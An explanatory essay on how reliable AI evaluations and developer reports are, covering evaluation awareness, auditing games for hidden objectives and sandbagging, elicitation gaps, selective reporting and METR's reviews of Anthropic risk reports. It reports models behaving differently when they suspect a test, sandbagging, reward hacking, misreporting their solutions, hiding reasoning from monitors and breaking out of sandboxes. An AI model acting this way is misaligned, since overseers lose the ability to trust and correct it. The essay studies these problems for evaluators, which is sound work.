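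Other researchers edit the model's written reasoning to add or remove the thought that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues report that such edits changed how often models took covert actions in a study by Schoen and colleagues (2025), but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models in a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026). The results may differ because the studies used different models or measured different behaviours.

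Developers can also intervene on a model's internal activity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how researchers record the model's activity on prompts about being tested and on matched prompts without that element, then take the difference. They subtract some of this difference while the model works, which should weaken its sense of being tested. Anthropic did this during automated audits, in which one AI model plays the users and tools in a range of scenarios while another responds. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with human misuse, but stayed below the rate for two earlier Claude models without any intervention. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, not the released one.

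The results for the next model were less clear. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the same experiment with three such differences on 200 scenarios, weighted towards those in which the model often mentioned being tested. Only one of the three both reduced these mentions and increased misaligned behaviour by a significant amount. As a control, the researchers subtracted differences that had nothing to do with testing, such as the difference between sentences about a train arriving and a train leaving. Some of these changed misaligned behaviour by a similar amount, so part of the increase may come from disturbing the model, regardless of what is subtracted. The testing-related differences can also carry unrelated content, and Anthropic has some evidence that one of the three makes the model friendlier and more conversational.

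Together, the experiments support OpenAI's statement that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But they don't give evaluators a single correction to apply, because the effect is small in some models and large in at least one recent case, and Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which even its direction varied between models.

### How far recognition can distort a result

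An evaluator can still put limits on the error. Suppose the scheduling agent invents a free slot in 5% of the calls it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 40% of the hospital's test calls, the test will show a rate of 3.4%:

measured rate = (0.4 × 1%) + (0.6 × 5%) = 3.4%

The shortfall of 1.6 points is the share of calls recognised (40%) multiplied by the change in behaviour (4 points). Correcting the result requires both numbers, but the share recognised is enough to set an upper limit. Even if the agent never misbehaves in a call it recognises, the true rate can't exceed the measured rate divided by the share of calls it fails to recognise. The true rate is therefore at most 1.4 times the measured rate if the agent recognises 29% of the calls, 1.75 times if it recognises 43%, and ten times if it recognises 90%. This limit ignores sampling error and assumes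 that the calls the agent recognises are otherwise like the rest.

These percentages are realistic. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos Preview, internal measurements showed unspoken awareness somewhere in about 29% of conversations, compared with seven of about 2,700 turns in a control sample from employees' real coding sessions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three other recent models. This is the share of audit transcripts in which internal readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, so it isn't comparable with the 29%. cheema fairly complains that Anthropic published the share but offered little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The amount of distortion depends on both the share and the size of the change.

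The upper limit can also show when awareness is not a good explanation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model is also more suspicious of tests, but this could explain the whole fall only if it recognised at least 85% of the scenarios as tests. If it recognised 43% of them, its rate in the others would be at most 5.4%, still far below 21%. The 43% comes from different tests, so this doesn't settle the matter.

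The limit that clean test results put on a model's real behaviour is weakest in the scenarios where evaluators most need it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested was concentrated in certain scenarios, such as those involving shutdown or high-stakes autonomy. If a model recognises nearly every shutdown scenario as a test, clean results on them put almost no limit on how it would behave in a real shutdown. An average across all scenarios would hide this. In a case that Ivanov quotes in a forum post, Apollo Research saw no egregious misalignment in early tests of a Claude model, but the model spoke of being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

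### Realistic tests, written reasoning and internal measurements

One remedy is to build tests from real use. In its audits of Mythos 5, Anthropic compared scenarios based on employees' real coding sessions, invented scenarios in a real coding environment, and invented scenarios in which another model simulated everything. The model showed the least awareness of being tested in the scenarios based on real sessions. By one of three measures, these were about as hard to tell from real work as actual sessions were, but by the other two, the model still treated them as much more test-like.

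Tests can probably be made only so realistic, because some of the situations evaluators care about are strange in themselves. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model acts as a purchasing assistant and is asked to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic suggests that the model might be just as suspicious in a real case, which would make the test a fair guide to its behavior. Anthropic can't check this because it has no reliable source of comparable real cases.

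The problem can affect hospitals too. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model found an order for ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin, which a machine would dispense at 15:00 with no pharmacist on duty. The model's reasoning described the situation as a classic safety test, then considered what the correct behaviour would be. A hospital that tests only with dramatic near misses may get the same response. The scheduling agent's ordinary work is much easier to imitate. Staff could replay last month's calls with the names and dates changed, and add an occasional difficult request.

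Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When a model writes that it is probably in a test, that is useful evidence that it suspects one, and the evaluator can set the run aside or examine it separately. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence that the model suspects nothing, as the UK institute's figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest. Outsiders often see only a summary of the reasoning, and *Value Leakage* warns that summaries may leave out remarks about testing. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model was among the most capable the company had tested at doing this and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

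That leaves internal measurements, which need white-box access. To check these measurements against an independent sign that a model recognizes a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to print a special symbol in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. They then tried to predict whether the symbol would appear from the model's earlier internal activity, using ten probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activity. None of these methods predicted the symbol reliably.

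The symbol stands in for awareness. The trained model printed it for 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but for only 5.0% of requests from HarmBench, a well-known test set of harmful requests. When the researchers told the model it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The result is therefore mostly about recognising exam questions. However, Donnelly and colleagues regard this as an easy case, which makes the failure of the measurements more discouraging.

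Anthropic's measures of test awareness worked somewhat better on groups of tests than on single tests. In Mythos 5, the measures agreed only weakly with one another, but all of them distinguished audits from real sessions on average and rose as scenarios became more suspicious. An evaluator could reasonably use such measures to decide which of two test sets is more realistic, but they are too unreliable to show that a model believed a particular test was real.

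Anthropic's other main reason for confidence is a track record. It says earlier Claude models have behaved in real use broadly as its pre-release tests led it to expect. This is a sensible argument, and it means that trust in the newest tests depends partly on how well the old ones predicted behaviour. The track record is also a developer report, and the argument would be much weaker if a new model were much better than its predecessors at recognising tests.

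### What deeper access adds

A model could also have an aim or ability that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants such an aim or ability in a model and other teams look for it. Because the first team knows what it planted, researchers can measure how well the other teams do.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes that didn't need it, because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams examined the model without knowing this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

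Only one team lost, so the result might partly reflect who was on that team. It also doesn't show which part of the deeper access mattered. The model had learned about the flaws from documents in its training data, so a team with the data could find the aim by searching, without examining the weights. And every team was examining a model that had such an aim, so the game couldn't measure how often they would wrongly report one in a model that didn't.

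Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, corrected that last weakness. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A "red team" at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers verify that these models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team had given some models odd but harmless habits as decoys. A "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

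The blue team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging the three that were not. In a second phase of up to 80 hours, the team could also train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly.

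| Game | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Prompts and replies only | The one team missed it |
| Hidden aim | Weights and training data | All three teams found it |
| Sandbagging, first phase | Prompts, transcripts and internal probes | 1 of 5 models judged correctly |
| Sandbagging, second phase | The same, plus training | 2 of 5 models judged correctly |

The sandbagging scores are poor, but five models are too few to say much about the blue team's skill. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time. The findings about individual methods are more useful. Black-box methods did worst. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also flagged the decoys. Training was the most effective. Every sandbagging model performed at its full ability after the blue team trained it on a single correct example of the test task. Training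 on different tasks did not work, nor did training the models not to refuse requests.

The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it is enough for many purposes. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon can use the score after training without knowing why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach to developers for now, but warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without being made to. All the sandbagging models in the main game came from one base model, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike much of the work that evaluators worry about.

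Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no practical amount of black-box testing will find. This matters most when the evaluator distrusts the developer or suspects that someone tampered with the training. There is little evidence so far that models sandbag without anyone having planted the behaviour. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no such sandbagging, but this is a developer's own report about a behaviour that is hard to detect.

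The games support giving evaluators the training data and letting them train the model on a few examples, at least when they are looking for a dangerous ability or a hidden aim. The case for giving them access to internal activity is weaker, because the probes produced false alarms and the teams found the probes' results hard to trust. Outside evaluators usually lack all three kinds of access, since they mostly have black-box access.

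### Ordinary errors

A test can mislead even when a model doesn't recognize it or hide its abilities. In the sandbagging game, some of the innocent models, which weren't underperforming on purpose, scored higher after training on a few examples, so their first scores had been too low. Evaluators call the difference between a measured score and the best a model can do the elicitation gap. It can come from an unclear prompt, missing tools, too little time to think or an unfamiliar answer format. Because the gap tends to make models look less capable than they are, a test can miss dangerous capabilities.

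The software around a model can change what the test measures. Anthropic screens requests to Claude Fable 5, and in its own apps it sends requests about certain risky topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, in an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Artificial Analysis counted those answers as Fable 5's. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. It reported that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions.

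Each of these scores has a reasonable use. A hospital buying Fable 5 will also get the older model's answers, so the blended score suits the hospital. If the older model does 20 points worse on the affected tasks, the overall score falls by only 1.6 points. But a blended biology score would measure almost only the older model, and someone who counted refusals as failures might conclude that Fable 5 had no knowledge of biology. An evaluator would need a version without the screening to test the underlying model's abilities, and Anthropic gave that version only to vetted partners.

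A single try per question can hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several chances, all five reached a best-case score of 100%, so they were able to solve these problems but did not do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-case and consistent scores ran from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

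The exam concentrates on known weak spots, so these figures don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. The original question in each family was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if failing it would look absurd. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and it matters little to an agent that answers the phone. The exam also tests single questions, not long tasks. With 136 families, each model's consistency score has a random error of about 3 points, so the exam can distinguish the best of the five models from the worst, but not models with similar scores.

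Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent handles 97% of calls correctly. If its errors are random, a patient who needs four calls to arrange a course of treatment has an 89% chance of getting through all four without a mistake. If the errors instead always affect the same callers, perhaps those with a particular accent, 97% of patients will never have a problem and 3% will have one on every call. The overall success rate is the same in both cases, so staff can tell them apart only by repeating the same call several times.

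This conflicts with the advice to use 50 different scripts to get the most precise overall rate from 50 calls. A hospital that can make more calls should do both, using many scripts once and repeating a smaller set. If it has to choose, it should consider which error would do more harm. An agent that fails the same patients every time is usually worse than one that occasionally fails anybody, because those patients can't solve the problem by calling back.

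### What success and failure are worth

Most of these errors can make a model fail a test of an ability it has, but few can make a model pass without the ability, so a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. How much stronger depends on how good the testing is. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without it would have a 1% chance of passing the test by luck. The table shows how likely the evaluator should think it is that the model has the ability after seeing the result.

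| Chance that the test brings out the ability, if it exists | Chance of ability after success | Chance of ability after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 80% | 99% | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 5% |

Success is nearly conclusive evidence of the ability in every row, so even a hurried test is worth running if it might succeed. After a model fails a weak test, the chance that it has the ability is still one in three. If one in five models with the ability would sandbag, or hide it, better prompting that doesn't stop the sandbagging can't make a failure stronger evidence than it is in the second row. Training on a few examples could, if the result from the sandbagging game also holds for models that nobody has altered.

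Even an apparent success needs checking. In peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sometimes gave slightly different numbers from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the grading software was wrongly flagging honest work. Counting these runs as passes would have credited the model with solving problems it had bypassed. Evaluators should read a sample of the successful transcripts and confirm that the questions were not in the model's training data.

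Bad behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability. It proves that the model can behave that way, but not how often it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's audits of Mythos Preview, internal readings suggested that the model took a request to buy uranium for a role-play exercise or a safety test. It refused, but another model might play along with a scene it took for fiction and still refuse a genuine buyer. Before using such an incident to predict how the system will treat real users, an evaluator should repeat the test in a more ordinary and believable setting. For example, if the scheduling agent gives a patient's test results to a man who says he is her former husband, the hospital should test it again with an ordinary call about a change of address and see whether he still gets them.

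## How far developers' reports match independent findings

The hospital can't check many points with its test calls, so it has to rely on the vendor for them. Most of the well-known gaps between developers' reports and independent findings have explanations other than lying. Some developers published only their best results or measured something different from what readers assumed, and some were wrong about their own systems.

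### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers should take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. Suppose every vendor of scheduling agents knows its score on a standard test, scores range evenly from 0 to 100, and vendors can withhold their scores but can't lie about them. If nobody published, buyers would expect about 50 from each vendor, so any vendor above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent vendors would then average 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every vendor except the worst has a reason to publish.

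Unravelling is complete only if publishing has no downside for the vendor, buyers know that the vendor has a score, and buyers are suspicious enough of silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the second condition. If each vendor has a one in four chance of not having run the test, vendors who score below 33 do better by staying silent, because buyers can't tell them from vendors with no score. Half the silent vendors then have no result and would average 50 if tested, while the other half average about 17, so buyers should expect 33 from a silent vendor. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, dropped the first condition. If publishing helps competitors and so hurts a vendor as much as losing 10 points, every vendor below 20 stays silent.

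An AI developer can explain a missing result in a system card by saying that it never ran the test or that the details would help a rival. An evaluator can remove the first excuse by asking directly whether the developer ran the test. Silence in reply to a direct question is more informative than an omission from a voluntary report. The US congressman Greg Casar used this approach in a follow-up letter to Anthropic about incidents in its security tests. He listed the questions that the company's first reply had left unanswered, including whether anyone at Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had noticed odd activity in the test environments before July 23. A company may have legal reasons for not answering, so silence doesn't prove that the answer is bad, but it shows an investigator where to look next.

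The third condition, that buyers are suspicious, was not met even in a laboratory experiment. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) showed one player a secret number from 1 to 5 and let that player decide whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed the number. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more when the guess was high. Revealing was free, lying was impossible, and everyone knew that the first player had a number, so in theory only players with a 1 should have kept quiet. Instead, players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, and they earned more by doing so because many guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden. Guessers became more sceptical when the researchers repeatedly told them the true number after they guessed. Buyers of AI systems rarely get such feedback about what a developer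 left out.

### How choosing the best result inflates it

Selective reporting can distort a score even when the developer measured it honestly. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will overstate the model's ability by about 15 points on average. The overstatement would be about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27.

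The overstatement is proportional to the noise, so longer tests reduce it. With 1,000 calls and a true success rate of 90%, the best of ten equally good agents would score only about 1.5 points above its true rate. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true differences between ten variants are as large as the noise, the winner will score about 22 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. A reader can't tell how much to subtract without knowing how many variants the developer tried. Testing the winner again on new questions solves the problem, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

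The website Chatbot Arena rates models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. A company that entered the same model twice and kept the higher rating would have gained several points on average from chance alone.

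The study describes a second advantage, which comes from data rather than luck. It estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. A developer with more data can train its models to please the Arena's voters. The site's operators replied that a company that submits more tests isn't treating its rivals unfairly. They may be right, but readers of the ratings still need to know how many tests there were. New votes after release will gradually correct a lucky score, but they won't remove an advantage gained by training for the voters' tastes.

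Meta's launch also showed that a developer may report results for a different version of a model from the one it releases. The company advertised an Arena rating that put Llama 4 Maverick in second place, but the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". When the Arena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd, as TechCrunch reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025). Testing the experimental version again might well have confirmed its high rating, so finding the difference required a test of the released version.

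### Reported scores and independent measurements

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 the following April and measured about 10%. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) gives several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful setup with more computing time, Epoch used a newer version of the problem set, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had shown in December. OpenAI had also published a lower figure for a less demanding setup, and that figure was close to Epoch's.

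OpenAI's 25% score on FrontierMath may have been a fair measurement of something that customers couldn't buy. An evaluator choosing a product should use Epoch's figure. One who wants to know what dangerous work a model could do with a large budget should take the higher figure seriously. Neither should treat the 15-point gap as a measure of OpenAI's honesty. However, OpenAI had paid for the creation of the benchmark and had access to a large part of its problems. Readers needed to know this when they first saw the score, but Epoch disclosed it only around the time of the o3 announcement.

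Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert setting used in the study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

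Epic disputed the study. In 2022 it revised the model, changed how it defined the start of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. Later work from Michigan suggests why the figures could differ so much. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders that test already suspects an infection, so the model may have been picking up the doctors' suspicions from their orders. A vendor could publish the first figure in good faith and still sell a model that gives almost no early warning. The buyer of a scheduling agent can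 similarly ask whether the calls counted as "successful" include those that a human took over halfway through.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of running its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it had expected to help simulated users with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most respects. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors.

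A company testing a rival's model has no reason to flatter it, which removes the usual bias. But the company could be too harsh instead, or the two companies could avoid embarrassing each other. The results are fairly reassuring on this point, because both companies published findings that favoured the competitor. However, each had built its tests while working on its own models, so the comparisons are less even than they look. The exercise also compared models rather than reports, so it does not show how often either company's earlier public statements were wrong.

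The o3 and sepsis cases became well known because the figures disagreed. Independent tests that confirm a developer's figure rarely make the news, so evaluators can't use famous discrepancies to estimate how often developers' figures are wrong. These cases are more useful for showing what to ask about: the version, the setup, the computing budget, the definition of success, and when the developer measured it.

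### What developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release. Part of the fall comes from new questions and newly included companies, so it doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive. The index also measures whether companies disclose information, not whether that information is true, so a company could score well with a long but inaccurate report.

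Outside evaluations fill some of the gaps in developers' reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later evaluations. The developers' coverage of social effects was sparse and often superficial, and on some topics, such as environmental impact and bias, it had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance in more depth, but they couldn't make up for missing information about where the training data came from, what the model cost, or who moderated content. An evaluator who can ask the developer only a limited number of questions should therefore use them on such matters, and run its own tests for bias.

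Stein-Perlman (2025), a critic of the companies' safety practices, argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers often conclude a model is safe without explaining how their tests of dangerous abilities support that conclusion. Some models did well on the tests, and their developers still concluded that the ability was missing. Weak elicitation, which fails to bring out a model's full abilities, makes such conclusions even less reliable.

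Companies might have good reasons that they haven't written down, but readers can't assess them. A developer that never said which result would count as dangerous can explain away any result. The hospital could ask its vendor what error rate would have stopped the agent's release. The answer deserves more trust if the vendor can show that it wrote the figure down before the trial than if it thinks of one during the meeting.

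### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most comparisons look at a single score, but METR has examined whole arguments in the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later disaster. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as the model planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. Its argument relied mainly on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely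 to have stable dangerous goals.

METR agreed with the conclusion, but not with all the reasoning. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this showed almost nothing about its ability on complex tasks. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by hiding its abilities. METR replied that such a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad aims almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating in its reasoning. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models.

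The review also changed the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, in large part because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. The fixes help readers, but they also mean that a reviewed report is probably more accurate than the same developer's unreviewed ones, so an evaluator shouldn't trust the unreviewed reports as much.

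METR reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. The tests couldn't fully support the conclusion, and METR also relied on the model's short track record. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

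METR's May 2026 review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was much less favourable. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. According to METR, Anthropic judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the automated tests. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions.

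Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer in 16 would hardly have changed the result, and METR did not suggest that the mistake was deliberate, but outsiders who saw only the summary could not have found it. More importantly, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research.

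Partial speed-up became the main issue in the next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, which came out in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

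The public wording was therefore consistent with what Anthropic believed, but a reader could easily have pictured a factor of 1.3. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

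| Review | Subject | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several weak supporting claims |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research, models as of July 2026 | Agreed that risk was low | Public report understated acceleration |

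METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but this is weaker support for Anthropic's reports than it seems. A developer could conclude that the risk is low through careful analysis or out of habit, and either way it would appear to be right as long as no catastrophe occurred. The more specific claims, such as survey counts and rates of progress, are a better guide to accuracy because someone can check them. Anthropic's record on these claims is mixed, and the two clearest problems both made the situation look less worrying than it was.

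The terms METR works under limit what its reviews can show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. A developer with a veto can choose which reviews the public sees, much as it can choose which benchmark scores to publish. The terms for METR's November work were better, since METR could say whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions.

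METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's own measurement of the pace of progress, and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up. This is the costly disclosure that Verrecchia described, and the reason is believable. But the public still has to trust METR's word about evidence that Anthropic selected, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

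### When developers are wrong about their own systems

A developer can also report something false because nobody there knows the truth. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon had not been running on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted about eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

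The cause was a single internal setting that, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so the fault also removed the records that would have exposed it. Many of the outside firms that hired the contractors lacked screening that would have stopped even an unsophisticated bad actor. Anthropic found the problem only after its previous risk report, from February. If someone had asked the company that month whether the filters covered the contractors, it might have said yes in good faith.

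An outsider's direct test would probably have missed the fault too, because the filters could have worked on every request sent through the service ordinary customers use while staying off for the contractors. To find it, someone would have had to send a test request from a contractor's account or notice that those accounts never produced an alert.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check all the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and another 378 from deliberate attempts to test the system. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. The result is encouraging, but it depends on how much dangerous material Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there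 are other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about.

A second case supports that conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases with the help of an AI agent. Anthropic later said that its staff, while gathering material for METR in August, had noticed that the search missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's request for the material led to the correction before METR had examined anything.

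Honesty and accuracy are therefore separate questions. Before Anthropic published the August report, it asked a copy of its Claude Mythos 5 model to review the section on misalignment and gave it access to many of the company's internal messages, confidential documents and code. According to Clubic, the model judged the section an honest and largely faithful account of what Anthropic believed, though it thought one passage was more reassuring than the facts justified. Even a perfect review of that kind would show only that a report matches the company's beliefs, so it couldn't have found the missing filters while everyone at Anthropic thought they were on.

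An evaluator can allow for this by asking how the developer knows. If a hospital asks a vendor, "Do you use recordings of our patients' calls for training?", the vendor may just repeat its policy. To answer "When did someone last check the training data for our recordings, and what did they find?", the vendor has to give a date and a result. If it has no date to give, the hospital knows that the vendor is only reporting what it believes.

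### What only developers can supply

Despite these failures, evaluators still need developer reports. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's work on the pace of research drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff, all of which METR was given. Outside testing could not have produced most of this. thezvi also points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, its rate of progress hadn't changed. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend. In this case, careful direct tests of every available product would have given a worse answer than the developer's data.

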